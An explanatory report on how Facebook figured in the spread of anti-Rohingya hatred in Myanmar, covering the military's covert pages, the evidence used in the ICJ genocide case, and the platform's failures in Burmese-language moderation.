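# Facebook and the spread of anti-Rohingya hatred in Myanmar

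## Facebook's arrival in Myanmar and the violence against the Rohingya

In August 2017 the Tatmadaw, the country's armed forces, began a campaign in western Myanmar that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, members of a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. By then, most people in Myanmar reached the internet through Facebook. Military officers, monks and nationalist politicians had used it for years to describe the Rohingya as invaders and terrorists. UN investigators, reporters, human rights groups and judges have since tried to establish how much the platform contributed to the violence.

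There is no serious dispute that people posted hatred of the Rohingya on Facebook. It is harder to prove that Facebook's software spread these posts further than the people who wrote them could have alone, and harder still to prove that any of the posts caused violence. The persecution of the Rohingya began long before Facebook existed, so the order of events helps to keep these claims separate.

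### The Rohingya and the loss of citizenship

Until 2017 most Rohingya lived in northern Rakhine State, along the Bangladeshi border. Their language is close to the one spoken in Chittagong, across the border, and they are mostly Muslim in a country where nearly nine people in ten are Buddhist. Successive governments have refused to use the name Rohingya. Officials call them "Bengalis" instead, implying that they descend from migrants who arrived under British rule, which began in Rakhine in the 1820s. The Rohingya trace their presence much further back. Muslims lived in the region well before the British came, and there was also heavy migration from Bengal afterwards, so no single date could fairly decide who belongs, although the law sets one.

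After independence in 1948, a family that had lived in the country for two generations could claim citizenship. Many Rohingya held identity cards and voted, and a few sat in parliament. The military government's Citizenship Law of 1982 based citizenship on ancestry instead. It gave full citizenship by birth to the "national races", meaning groups settled in the country before 1823, the year before the first war with Britain. Officials later used a list of 135 such groups that did not include the Rohingya.

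Legally, people who were already citizens in 1982 stayed citizens. Much of the actual loss of citizenship came through the handling of identity documents. From 1989 officials collected the old identity cards to issue new ones, and many Rohingya handed theirs in and got nothing back. In the 1990s the state gave them temporary white cards, which did not prove citizenship. It cancelled those too in 2015, and their holders lost the vote. In its genocide judgment of November 2026, *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the International Court of Justice treats citizenship first among the discriminatory laws and policies, ahead of the restrictions on marriage, births and birth certificates.

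Some 200,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh in 1978 during an operation by the army and immigration authorities, and about 250,000 fled in 1991 and 1992. Most later returned to Myanmar, many under pressure.

After a Buddhist woman was raped and murdered in May 2012, ethnic Rakhine, who are Buddhists, and Rohingya fought in two waves across Rakhine State. Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar*, a 2018 investigation, reports that "scores" were killed and 140,000 people displaced, most of them Muslims. International Business Times' *Buddhist-Muslim Clashes Erupt In Mandalay, Myanmar, Triggered By Blog Post* gives a UN figure of nearly 300 deaths. That looks high, since a July 2014 news report carried by GCPEA, a coalition that tracks attacks on schools, counted at least 250 deaths in Buddhist-Muslim clashes nationwide over two years.

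Only 1.1 percent of Myanmar's population used the internet in 2012, according to figures from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, that Reuters used. The clashes, the displacement and the camps in which many of the displaced Rohingya then had to live therefore did not depend on a mass audience on Facebook. Online activity may still have had some influence, since a few connected people can start a rumour that then spreads by word of mouth.

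### How Facebook became the internet

Decades of military rule had kept Myanmar among the least connected countries in the world. A SIM card cost more than $200, which was more than most households could afford. In 2013 the quasi-civilian government that had succeeded the junta opened the telecoms market, and Telenor of Norway and Ooredoo of Qatar soon began competing with the state-owned phone company. The price of a SIM card fell to as little as $2. Reuters reported that by 2016 nearly half the population had a mobile subscription, and that most buyers had chosen smartphones with internet access.

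These people came online all at once, on phones. Few had ever owned a computer or used email, and they weren't used to searching the web or visiting a newspaper's own site. They came to rely on Facebook instead because shops sold phones with the app already installed, and staff would often open an account for the customer at the counter. Some operators also offered Facebook without data charges, an arrangement known as zero-rating. Facebook's own version, Free Basics, ran in Myanmar from 2016 to 2017 through the state-owned operator and gave free access to Facebook and a small selection of other sites. A customer with little credit could therefore read a post for free but might have to pay to check it against a source elsewhere on the web.

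By 2018 Facebook had about 18 million users in Myanmar, roughly a third of the population and nearly everyone who was online. Newspapers published on it, and ministries used it to make announcements. When President Htin Kyaw resigned in March 2018, his office broke the news on Facebook. Reuters noted that the company had not planned this dominance. As a result of it, lies on Facebook had little competition for readers' attention.

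### Mandalay, July 2014

An early case of a Facebook rumour followed by killing occurred in Mandalay, the country's second city, a few weeks before Ooredoo and Telenor opened their networks. Mandalay is hundreds of kilometres from northern Rakhine, and the targets were Muslims in general.

In 2003, the old junta sentenced Ashin Wirathu, a monk who lived in Mandalay, to 25 years in prison for inciting violence against Muslims. He was released in an amnesty in 2012 and became the best-known preacher of the 969 movement. The digits stand for the attributes of the Buddha, his teaching and the monkhood. Supporters put 969 stickers in shop windows so that Buddhists could shop there and shun Muslim businesses. Wirathu preached that Muslims were trying to take over the country by marrying Buddhist women and having many children. His sermons circulated on DVD as well as online, and the movement had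 a national following while internet access was still rare.

At the end of June 2014, Thit Htoo Lwin, a popular Burmese news site, published a story accusing two Muslim brothers who owned a Mandalay teashop of raping a Buddhist employee. New Mandala, an academic website on Southeast Asia, examined an online version of the accusation. That version called the owners "wealthy Bengali-Muslim brothers" and their teashops a cover for drug trafficking. It gave a date and a road for the alleged rape, and identified the traffic lights where police had supposedly found the victim. New Mandala argued that such details made an invented story look like reporting. The word "Bengali" probably also linked the brothers to the Rohingya in readers' minds, since officials used it for the Rohingya.

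Wirathu shared the story on Facebook. Thit Htoo Lwin later took it down, but according to Global Voices' *Blocking Facebook* (2014), talk of it had gone viral on Facebook, so deleting the original made no difference. On the evening of 1 July, several hundred people, many of whom had seen the post, gathered around the teashop. Over the next days, men with sticks, metal pipes and saws roamed the city. Two people died, one Buddhist and one Muslim. Global Voices reported 14 people injured, while AFP's *False rape claim behind latest religious clashes in Myanmar* (2014) reported more than 20.

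The rape accusation was false. Police found that someone had paid the woman to make it, and a court later sentenced five people, including her, to 21 years in prison for their part in starting the riots.

The payment complicates the common view that Facebook caused the Mandalay riot. Human Rights Watch (2014) suspected within days that the violence was planned. Demonstrators had already gathered at a Mandalay courthouse that week over a separate rape case against a Buddhist supporter of Wirathu. Aung San Suu Kyi, who led the opposition National League for Democracy, was due in the city on the Sunday for a rally on constitutional reform, part of which Wirathu opposed. A forged party memo circulating on Facebook claimed that the League meant to use the riots to protect Muslims. The following year the US-based group Justice Trust blamed the riots on "hidden hands", meaning behind-the-scenes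 organisers with ties to political and religious groups. Coconuts' *The 5 most explosive allegations from the new report on communal violence* judged its case persuasive. A Muslim member of a local interfaith group also criticised the police in the report that GCPEA carried, saying, "Police could have stopped the mob but they did not."

If the organisers' account is right, people who wanted a riot used Facebook to gather a crowd quickly and at almost no cost. The Burmese-American writer Kenneth Wong described the danger at the time as "one irresponsible news story and a few thousand mouse clicks on Facebook".

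The government believed that the platform mattered. After an intermediary failed to reach anyone at Facebook in the United States overnight, the President's Office had access to the site blocked in Mandalay. The Diplomat's *The Meaning of the Mandalay Riots in Myanmar* (2014) quotes an interview in which the police chief Win Kaung told *The Irrawaddy*, a Burmese magazine, "Yes, we blocked it." He called the step necessary to stop the violence. Zaw Htay, an official in the President's Office, later said that the block had ended the clashes. That may be true, but the authorities also imposed a night-time curfew and made arrests in the same few days, so the timing does not show which of these measures worked.

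### October 2016 and August 2017

Suu Kyi's party won the November 2015 election and took office the following spring. The army-written constitution kept the ministries of defence, home affairs and border affairs under military control, so her government did not command the forces in Rakhine. Their commander-in-chief was Senior General Min Aung Hlaing.

On 9 October 2016 Rohingya militants, most armed with knives and sticks and only a few with guns, attacked three border police posts in northern Rakhine and killed nine officers. The group behind the attack soon took the name Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army, or ARSA. The Tatmadaw responded with what it called "clearance operations", which were officially searches for militants. During these operations soldiers and police burned villages and killed and raped people, and tens of thousands of Rohingya fled to Bangladesh. The genocide case that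 The Gambia, a West African state, later brought against Myanmar begins with the events of these months (Pronti, *The Gambia v. Myanmar*, 2026). In March 2017 the UN Human Rights Council responded to the violence by creating a Fact-Finding Mission, which published its main findings in *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission on Myanmar* (UN Human Rights Council, 2018).

The second and much larger campaign followed less than a year later. On 24 August 2017 a commission under Kofi Annan, the former UN secretary-general, published its recommendations on Rakhine, which included a review of the citizenship law. In the early hours of the next day ARSA attacked about 30 police posts and an army base, killing around a dozen members of the security forces. New clearance operations began within hours in many places at once, including villages where no attacks had taken place.

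The International Court of Justice examined three villages at length: Min Gyi (which the Rohingya call Tula Toli), Chut Pyin and Maung Nu. Survivors from Min Gyi told UN investigators that soldiers trapped people against a riverbank, separated the men from the women and shot the men. The soldiers then took women and girls into houses, raped them, and set fire to the houses with the victims inside. The court also considered seven other villages, including Inn Din, where soldiers and local Buddhists killed ten Rohingya men. Two Reuters journalists went to prison after investigating that massacre.

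Myanmar has always said that it was fighting terrorists. The court accepted that the ARSA attacks took place but rejected counterterrorism as an explanation for the campaign. It found, by nine votes to six, that Myanmar had committed genocide.

The judgment's figures for the toll are now the most authoritative. *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* (2026), a paragraph-by-paragraph guide to the judgment, gives them as at least 10,000 people killed, more than 700,000 driven into Bangladesh in 2017, and about 392 villages partly or wholly destroyed. News accounts agree closely. ABC News' *In a landmark judgment, top UN court says Myanmar committed genocide* (2026) reports "about 10,000" dead rather than "at least" 10,000, and Reuters' *Top UN court finds Myanmar committed genocide against Muslim Rohingya* (van den Berg and Deutsch, 2026) reports hundreds of villages burned or razed.

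The number of dead is less certain than the numbers of refugees and burned villages. Aid agencies could count refugees as they reached the camps, and satellite photographs show burned villages even where the government bars entry. The death toll is an estimate from the Fact-Finding Mission, as YAC News' *World court rules Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya* (2026) notes. Myanmar refused the mission entry, so it had to work largely from interviews with survivors outside the country. Where whole families died together, there may have been nobody left to report their deaths. According to a legal analysis that YAC News cites, the judges also found that soldiers raped at least 1,834 women and girls.

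The authorities later cleared many of the burned villages and built new infrastructure on the land. About 1.2 million Rohingya refugees now live in Bangladesh, most of them in camps in Cox's Bazar district.

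## The military's covert Facebook pages and the use of deleted posts as evidence

Wirathu and Min Aung Hlaing spread hatred of the Rohingya on Facebook under their own names. In early September 2017, during the clearance operations, Min Aung Hlaing wrote on his page that the "Bengali problem" was an "unfinished job". In October 2018 the New York Times reported that the military had also spread hatred covertly for about five years, through pages that looked like fan clubs and news sites. Readers could not tell these posts from those of ordinary users. A court deciding what a state did has to distinguish them, because a state is responsible for what its soldiers publish on orders but generally not for what its citizens write on their own.

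### How the operation worked

*A Genocide Incited on Facebook, With Posts From Myanmar's Military* (Mozur, 2018) relied on five people who asked for anonymity because they feared for their safety. They described an operation with hundreds of staff, perhaps as many as 700. Officers worked in shifts at bases in the foothills near the capital, Naypyidaw, and all but the top leaders had to leave their phones at the door. Besides posting, the officers collected intelligence on popular accounts and criticised posts unfavourable to the military.

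The teams set up pages about pop stars, models and other celebrities, along with pages that looked like news outlets, and built large followings for them. They then used the same pages to distribute lurid photographs, false news and inflammatory posts, often about Muslims. Followers had no obvious reason to suspect that this material came from the military.

The military sometimes took over pages that already had a following. Ohn Maung, an army sniper, had won national acclaim after he was wounded in battle, and many people followed his page to read about a soldier's daily life. Two of the sources said that a military team eventually took over the page and posted propaganda, including posts that portrayed the Rohingya as terrorists.

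Other accounts had few followers and worked mainly in the comments. Their operators shared the larger pages' posts, shouted down critics and provoked arguments between other users. Myat Thu, a researcher who studies propaganda on Facebook, told Mozur that the campaign resembled Russian ones. Three of the sources said that some officers had studied psychological warfare and hacking in Russia, and one said that returning officers lectured their colleagues. The army also had its own experience from the junta years, when it worked to discredit the BBC's and Voice of America's radio broadcasts. A veteran of that period remembered being taught that if a quarter of a false story is true, people will more easily believe the rest. One hoax that fits this rule combined a real photograph of Aung San Suu Kyi in a wheelchair with an invented trip to South Korea for Botox injections. The teams also often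 posted photographs of corpses and falsely called them evidence of massacres by Rohingya.

The pages' links to the military were occasionally visible. Opposite Eyes, a blog that later moved to Facebook, mixed military news with attacks on the Rohingya and other minorities, and had no open ties to the army. Moe Htet Nay, an activist who monitored it, recalled a post about a military victory in Kachin State, in the north, that appeared before the news was public. A senior officer commented that the information should be removed, and it was.

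Researchers who followed the campaign thought it was meant to make people feel so threatened that they would look to the military for protection. In September 2017, military intelligence warned Buddhists and Muslims separately that the other group was about to attack. The same purpose could explain the hoaxes about Suu Kyi, since she was the army's main rival for public trust.

Facebook confirmed many of the details. Its head of cybersecurity policy, Nathaniel Gleicher, said the company had found covert propaganda "directly linked to the Myanmar military". Facebook could check who controlled a page but could not count the staff at a military base, so the claims about 700 staff, shift work and training in Russia depend on the anonymous sources.

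Douek (2018) wrote in *Facebook's Role in the Genocide in Myanmar* that the reporting complicated the usual narrative about the company. Much of the earlier criticism concerned Facebook's failure to remove hateful posts, which a reviewer who reads Burmese can recognise. But a beauty page run by soldiers may post nothing objectionable for months, and the evidence against it is in account records that only Facebook can see.

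### The removals of 2018 and the ban of 2021

On 27 August 2018 the Fact-Finding Mission called for Min Aung Hlaing and five other commanders to be investigated and prosecuted for genocide and other crimes. Facebook banned the top generals the same day, according to Frontier Myanmar's *Facebook ordered to release anti-Rohingya posts for genocide case*. The company banned 20 individuals and organisations, including the military's television network, Myawady. Six of the 52 pages it took down belonged to those it had banned. It removed the other 46 for "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", its term for accounts or pages that work together while hiding who runs them. Almost 12 million people had followed the pages and accounts removed that day.

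The August removals were incomplete. In October, after questions from the New York Times, Facebook removed another group of supposed entertainment, beauty and information pages that it had linked to the military. These had 1.3 million followers, according to Mozur. In December it removed 425 more pages.

Facebook imposed its widest ban after Min Aung Hlaing seized power in the coup of 1 February 2021. Later that month it barred the Tatmadaw as a whole, military-controlled media, and advertising by military-linked companies.

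Each removal also took evidence out of public view. Anyone who had not saved a post could no longer read it, and outsiders had never been able to see who administered the pages. But Facebook had kept copies of what it removed in August 2018.

### The Gambia's request for the deleted posts

The Gambia filed its genocide case against Myanmar at the International Court of Justice in November 2019, on behalf of the 57 members of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation. In June 2020, The Gambia asked a federal court in Washington to order Facebook to hand over the removed material and related records. It relied on a US law that lets judges require people and companies in the United States to provide evidence for foreign and international tribunals.

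Facebook called the request "extraordinarily broad", according to Robertson's *Judge orders Facebook to hand over Myanmar officials' hate posts*. Its main legal objection was based on the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which generally forbids companies that carry or store messages for the public from disclosing the contents. The exceptions include disclosure with the sender's consent and disclosure to US police who have a warrant, but there is no general exception for a foreign government that needs evidence for a lawsuit. The act covers only some of the data on a company's servers, including copies kept "for purposes of backup protection". The two sides disagreed about whether posts that Facebook had taken down still counted as backups.

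Zia Faruqui, a magistrate judge, ruled for The Gambia in September 2021. He reasoned that once Facebook had permanently removed the posts, the copies it kept were no longer backups, so the act did not protect them. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, quotes his warning that refusing the request meant "throwing away the opportunity to understand how disinformation begat genocide". Faruqui assumes there that disinformation led to genocide, but he was ruling only on access to evidence, so his order is not a finding about what the posts caused.

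The Gambian authorities headed their statement "The Gambia beats Facebook", but the company, by then renamed Meta, asked for a review. In December 2021 District Judge James Boasberg vacated the part of the order that required Meta to disclose the contents of private communications. He held that the act still protected them after Facebook had removed the accounts. A practical argument for that reading is that a platform could otherwise free itself to disclose anyone's private messages by banning that person.

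Facebook was also sharing data with the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), which the UN Human Rights Council created in 2018 to collect evidence of crimes and prepare it for courts. The IIMM's head, Nicholas Koumjian, complained publicly in August 2020 that Facebook had given it nothing, and the company delivered a first set of data later that month. Frontier Myanmar reported that Facebook pointed to these voluntary disclosures when it lost before Judge Faruqui the following year.

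The Stored Communications Act did not bar all such sharing. The covert pages had been public, and the act restricts disclosure of records about an account, such as who ran it and from which internet address, less strictly than disclosure of message contents. Those records were what investigators most needed to connect a celebrity page to a military barracks. But because sharing was voluntary, the company decided what to share and when.

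### The IIMM's study of 43 pages

The IIMM's *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook*, published in March 2024, covers posts from July to December 2017 on 43 pages that Facebook removed in August 2018. The company removed six of the pages over human rights violations and 37 for coordinated inauthentic behaviour. The period includes the 55 days before the ARSA attacks of 25 August and the clearance operations that followed.

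Investigators found 10,485 items that met their definition of hate speech, an average of about 57 a day, or a little more than one per page each day. The posts presented the Rohingya as a threat to Buddhism and to Myanmar's other ethnic groups. The pages often carried the same material, so there were presumably fewer distinct messages.

The IIMM concluded that all 43 pages belonged to a single network with clear ties to the military. It had three main signs to go on:

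- Pages often had creators, administrators or editors in common.
- People often posted to different pages from the same IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection.
- The same material often appeared on several pages, sometimes within minutes.

Some of these signs are stronger than others. Mobile operators often route many customers through one IP address, so two strangers can share one. Identical posts may only mean that one page's staff copy another's. A shared administrator is harder to explain innocently, because somebody has to give that person control of each page. Taken together over six months, the signs make coincidence very unlikely. They also provide a different kind of evidence from the anonymous accounts in the New York Times, and support at least their central claim that the military secretly ran pages that seemed unconnected. The IIMM called the campaign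 "systematic and coordinated", according to an AFP report carried by SpaceWar.

The way the pages were chosen limits what the study can prove. Facebook had already picked them out, most of them because it believed they were secretly working together for the military. Their military ties are therefore unsurprising, although the investigators did test the connection themselves. More importantly, the study does not compare the pages with the rest of Facebook. Monks, politicians and ordinary users also posted hatred of the Rohingya, and without a count of their posts, the 10,485 items could have been most of the anti-Rohingya hate speech on Facebook in those months or a small part of it.

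The study also could not measure what the posts did to readers. To show an effect on violence, researchers would need to know who saw the posts and whether those people behaved differently from similar people who did not. The study does show that the military was promoting hatred of the Rohingya while its soldiers were attacking them. That is useful evidence for a court trying to work out the state's intentions, even if the posts persuaded nobody.

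### The Facebook evidence at the International Court of Justice

The IIMM gave its Facebook study to both sides in the genocide case, along with eight other analytical reports and 40 witness statements. Both sides relied extensively on its material, according to the IIMM's *The Gambia v. Myanmar Case at the ICJ*. The court hears disputes between states, so the defendant was Myanmar, not Meta, and the verdict does not make the company legally responsible for the genocide.

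At the January 2026 hearings, The Gambia's lawyers spent much of one day on the military's fake accounts (Hunt, 2026, *International Court*). They used the IIMM's analysis to argue that the military had deliberately produced and spread the propaganda (Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case*). They also cited open calls to violence, including a video posted on Facebook in August 2017 in which a soldier said, "We will clear the villages where those animals live," and told listeners who could carry a sword to bring one. The lawyer Jessica Jones called it "clear encouragement of genocidal violence" (Johnson, 2026, *Myanmar's Rohingya People Called 'Muslim Dogs' Before Attacks, ICJ Hears*).

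Before using such evidence, the court had to decide how far to trust the people who had collected it, as the international lawyer Marko Milanovic explains in *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The court requires "fully conclusive" proof of genocide, which Milanovic regards as practically the same as the criminal standard, beyond reasonable doubt. The Fact-Finding Mission had worked to a lower standard, "reasonable grounds to believe", so the judges used its findings with some caution, although they considered its methods rigorous. They gave considerable weight to the IIMM's reports because the mechanism had collected its evidence with the criminal standard in mind.

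The International Court of Justice discusses hate speech in paragraphs 153 to 168 of its judgment, as part of its account of the historical treatment of the Rohingya. It looks first at Min Aung Hlaing and the Tatmadaw, then at what it calls the "Facebook military network". It returns to hate speech in paragraphs 402 to 404, when it considers whether Myanmar intended to destroy the Rohingya as a group.

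Killing large numbers of people is genocide in law only if the killers intend to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. Governments rarely announce such an aim, so judges usually have to infer it from conduct, and the court accepts that inference only if no other is reasonable. Hate speech was part of the general context, along with discriminatory laws, earlier military operations and forced displacement. The court also considered the selective burning of Rohingya villages, sexual violence, attacks on children, and the organisation and scale of the campaign.

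deHahn (2026), in *International Court of Justice's judgment on Myanmar's genocide of Rohingya people*, quotes the central passage. Myanmar had "portrayed the Rohingya both as subhuman and as a violent threat", the judges wrote, and had thereby contributed to a climate in which people could target the group for destruction. That is a finding about the effect of state hostility in general. The judges did not need to work out how much of the climate came from Facebook, and three paragraphs on hate speech, out of nearly fifty on the signs of intent, suggest that the verdict did not depend mainly on the posts.

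The nine-to-six finding of genocide was the court's first against any state. The judges held by the same majority that Myanmar had failed to prevent genocide, and by eleven votes to four that it had failed to punish those responsible. Myanmar must now investigate suspects, allow the Rohingya to return safely, and restore their property or pay compensation. It has two years to report on restitution and proposed compensation. AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling 'not fair'* (2026) reported that Myanmar's presidential spokeswoman called the ruling unfair the day after the judgment.

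The six dissenters were Vice-President Sebutinde, Judges Tomka, Abraham, Xue and Nolte, and Judge ad hoc Kress. They did not doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed serious human rights violations. But they disagreed that intent to destroy the Rohingya was the only reasonable explanation, and thought the military might instead have meant to drive them out or punish them collectively. This was arguable because, according to deHahn, the court found that the security forces had killed 1.2 percent of the Rohingya in the country, while a far larger share fled. The Gambia had answered that genocide law sets no minimum number of dead.

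The Facebook posts do little to settle this disagreement by themselves. An army would have much the same reason to call a minority animals and terrorists whether it wanted to expel them or destroy them. The posts are stronger evidence when read alongside what soldiers did in the villages, which is how the majority used them.

Milanovic argues in *Gambia v. Myanmar* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the majority applied the court's established test but treated the evidence more flexibly than in its earlier cases about Bosnia and Croatia. In those cases, the court could rely on the judgments of the UN criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. In this case, the court relied mainly on UN investigators, so no criminal trial had tested the Facebook evidence before the court considered it.

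The judges found by 14 votes to one that Myanmar had not directly and publicly incited private persons to commit genocide, according to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*. Of The Gambia's claims, this seems the closest to the Facebook posts. Hate speech can still be evidence of intent, because a post that calls the Rohingya vermin can reveal how the military saw them. But direct incitement requires more than general hatred, however vicious. The speaker has to urge an audience to commit genocide, either explicitly or in terms the audience will understand that way.

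Incitement to genocide is a crime whether or not anyone acts on it, so a court can decide such a claim without asking whether the words led to violence. The 14–1 vote therefore does not mean the posts had no effect. The court held Myanmar responsible for doing nothing to restrain the civilians who joined soldiers in attacking the Rohingya, and it did not have to establish what those civilians had read on Facebook.

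## Why Facebook's moderation left the posts up

The military's covert pages were hard to recognise from their content alone, but much of the other hatred on Facebook was obvious to anyone who read Burmese. In August 2018 Reuters published "Hatebook", an investigation based on more than 1,000 posts, comments, images and videos attacking the Rohingya or other Muslims in Myanmar. Its reporters had collected them with the Human Rights Center at UC Berkeley's law school. Nearly all were in Burmese, and some had been up for six years. Users called Muslims dogs, maggots and rapists, and urged others to shoot them or feed them to pigs. Facebook's rules already banned "violent or dehumanising speech" about ethnic groups. When Reuters pointed out some of the posts, the company said "All of it violated our policies" and removed them.

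The reporters went looking for hate speech, so their collection can't be used to estimate what share of it Facebook normally caught. Facebook removed some of the examples during the research, but the vast majority were still up in early August. Posts that plainly broke the rules could therefore stay online for years, which suggests that the problem was enforcement rather than the rules.

### From report to decision

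Facebook relied heavily on users to report hate speech. Its reviewers worked through a queue of mostly user-reported posts rather than searching for hate speech themselves, so a post could stay up if everyone who saw it agreed with it.

In 2014, Facebook users in Myanmar could write in Burmese, but the site's menus, including those for reporting posts, were in English, which most people in the country do not speak. Even users who understood the menus could report the wrong part of a post. One post, which users shared 229 times, showed a photograph of an aid worker in Rakhine State and called him "a traitor to the nation". An activist reported it, and Facebook replied that the photo broke no rules. After six weeks of complaints, an employee explained that the report had covered the photo but not the words above it.

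When a user reported a post, it went to a reviewer who probably could not read it. In 2014 Facebook had one reviewer who spoke Burmese, a contractor in Dublin. A second started in early 2015. Other posts from Myanmar went to English speakers in Manila, where the consultancy Accenture ran an outsourced review operation codenamed Project Honey Badger. A former worker there told Reuters that when the team did not understand a post, "we would say, 'I don't know the language,'" and leave the problem to Facebook.

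In 2015 about four Burmese speakers in Manila and Dublin reviewed posts from 7.3 million active users in Myanmar, roughly one for every 1.8 million. Accenture moved the project to Kuala Lumpur by 2016 because it could recruit Burmese staff more easily there. By June 2018 about 60 people reviewed posts from Myanmar, one for every 300,000 users. Facebook's Asia-Pacific policy director, Mia Garlick, would say only that the company had "dozens of reviewers", according to WIRED's *How Facebook's Rise Fueled Chaos and Confusion in Myanmar*. Facebook said that when its reviewers did not cover the language of a report, it consulted people who knew that language.

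Reviewers who could read a post had little time to think about it. Former monitors of Southeast Asian content told Reuters they had often judged 1,000 or more items a day, which leaves less than half a minute for each in an eight-hour shift. They also said they were trained to leave a post up when in doubt. Facebook replied that it set no quotas and encouraged reviewers to take the time they needed.

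Facebook's machine translation was poor, which limited any help it could give English-speaking reviewers. A post from August 2017 said "Kill all the kalars that you see in Myanmar", using a slur for Muslims and people of South Asian descent. When Reuters tried Facebook's new translation feature on it a year later, the result was "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar." The company said it detected hate speech with a different system, so the mistake is not direct evidence of how well detection worked. But a reviewer who saw only that translation would have had no reason to remove the post.

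### Two codes for one word

The way phones stored Burmese text caused a further problem for Facebook's detection software. Unicode, the international standard for storing text as numbers, gives each Burmese letter and sign its own number and fixes the order in which software stores them. Zawgyi, a font encoding that became popular in Myanmar before most devices handled Unicode Burmese properly, uses many of the same numbers for different signs and sometimes stores them in a different order. More than 90 percent of the country's phones used Zawgyi in 2018, according to BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), which Facebook commissioned.

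The word for "Myanmar" shows the difference:

| Encoding | Codes stored for မြန်မာ |
|---|---|
| Unicode | 1019 103C 1014 103A 1019 102C |
| Zawgyi | 103B 1019 1014 1039 1019 102C |

The two versions of the word look the same on a screen when each is shown in the right font, but their codes differ. The word begins with the consonant *m*, code 1019, and a sign that curls around it. Unicode stores the consonant first and then the sign, as 103C. Zawgyi stores the sign first, as 103B, a code that Unicode uses for a different sign. A filter that searches for the Unicode sequence will therefore miss the same word in Zawgyi. Software can guess which encoding a post uses and convert it, but a short comment contains few clues.

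The slur *kalar* has the same codes in both encodings, so a simple filter can find it in either. In 2017 Facebook began removing posts that contained it. Global Voices' *Facebook Bans Racist Word 'Kalar' in Myanmar, Triggers Collateral Censorship* (2017) includes screenshots from users who soon tested the ban with harmless sentences. Facebook removed a post about sitting on a chair and eating split-pea curry, because the Burmese words for "chair" and "split pea" both contain *kalar*. It also removed a post that asked whether a doctor cures people, because the verb "cure" followed by the question particle is spelled the same as the slur, and Burmese writers don't normally put spaces between words.

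A year after Facebook banned the word "kalar", Reuters still found threats that used it. One post, online since December 2013, urged readers to fight "damn kalars" as Hitler had fought the Jews. Facebook had removed posts about food under the ban but left this one up. The ban also did not cover the many posts that called the Rohingya "Bengalis" or terrorists instead.

### Warnings from 2013 onwards

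Facebook had heard about most of these problems years earlier. In November 2013 Aela Callan, an Australian filmmaker studying at Stanford University, met Elliott Schrage, the company's vice president of communications and public policy. She had been researching online hatred after the 2012 violence, when one nationalist group ran a page called the "Kalar Beheading Gang". Schrage referred her to internet.org, Facebook's project for bringing poor countries online, and to two other officials. Callan told Reuters that none of them could deal with the actual problem.

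Matt Schissler, a researcher, warned Facebook repeatedly between March and December 2014. He and other activists sent examples, including a page whose name included a threat to "genocide all of the Muslims". Facebook removed the page. Company staff, including Garlick, also joined activists and researchers in a private Facebook group, where the complaint about the aid worker's photograph was finally answered.

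The Myanmar government also complained to Facebook, asking Chris Tun, then a consultant at Deloitte, to contact the company after the Mandalay riots of July 2014. Tun eventually helped arrange meetings at which Facebook promised to check pages that officials reported by email and take them down if necessary. He found that the government first had to translate the Burmese posts into English. "Honestly, Facebook had no clue about Burmese content," he said. Relying on officials' reports was also an odd way to address hatred of the Rohingya, since the government refused to use the minority's name.

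In March 2015 Schissler spoke to more than a dozen employees at Facebook's headquarters in California. Two months later David Madden, a technology entrepreneur who had founded the Yangon start-up centre Phandeeyar, gave a talk there. About a dozen people attended in person, including Garlick, and others watched by video. Madden showed them a doctored picture of Aung San Suu Kyi in a Muslim headscarf, which people had shared on Facebook to suggest that she sympathised with Muslims. He told Reuters that Facebook was "warned so many times" and that he and his colleagues contacted the company "many dozens" of times over the following years.

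Most of this history comes from the people who gave the warnings, and they naturally remember their warnings as clear. But Reuters saw emails between Callan and Schrage and messages from the private group, and Garlick did not dispute the general account. She conceded that Facebook had been "too slow to respond" when activists and academics raised concerns.

Facebook responded in small ways. It removed individual pages, introduced a Burmese interface with the help of volunteer translators, and added reviewers through Accenture. By mid-2018 it had also banned Wirathu, two other monks and the nationalist organisation Ma Ba Tha. But it still had no employees in Myanmar, where its active users had more than doubled since Madden's talk. In practice it depended on local volunteers to notice danger and to warn it through their personal contacts.

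### The chain messages of September 2017

That arrangement failed during the clearance operations, when two chain letters spread on Messenger, Facebook's private messaging service. One warned Buddhists that Muslims would attack on 11 September, and the other warned Muslims to expect violence from Buddhist nationalists on the same day, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Groups in Myanmar fire back at Zuckerberg*. Anonymous sources quoted by the New York Times later attributed the warnings to military intelligence.

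A hate speech filter would have struggled to catch the letters even if it had processed Burmese perfectly, because a warning of this kind does not need to contain slurs. Many people who forwarded the letters presumably thought they were protecting their friends. Facebook had not yet given users a way to report the letters in Messenger, and local organisations contacted the company themselves.

In a 2018 interview with Vox, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented the episode as a success. According to BuzzFeed, he seemed to credit Facebook's "systems" with finding and stopping the messages. Phandeeyar and five other groups replied in an open letter on 5 April (Myanmar civil society organizations, 2018). They wrote, "We believe your system, in this case, was us," and called the case "the very opposite of effective moderation". They complained that Facebook relied too much on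 outsiders, had no proper channel for emergencies, avoided working with local people to find lasting solutions, and told them too little about what it was doing.

The groups said that more than four days passed between the first messages and their warning reaching Facebook. By then the letters had spread across the country and caused "at least three violent incidents", according to their statement in AFP (2018). The statement is rare in blaming particular messages on a Facebook service for particular acts of violence. But the count is the groups' own, and the fighting in Rakhine had already frightened people, so the attackers might have acted anyway. The letters also spread because users forwarded them, so the case is not evidence about the effects of Facebook's ranking of posts.

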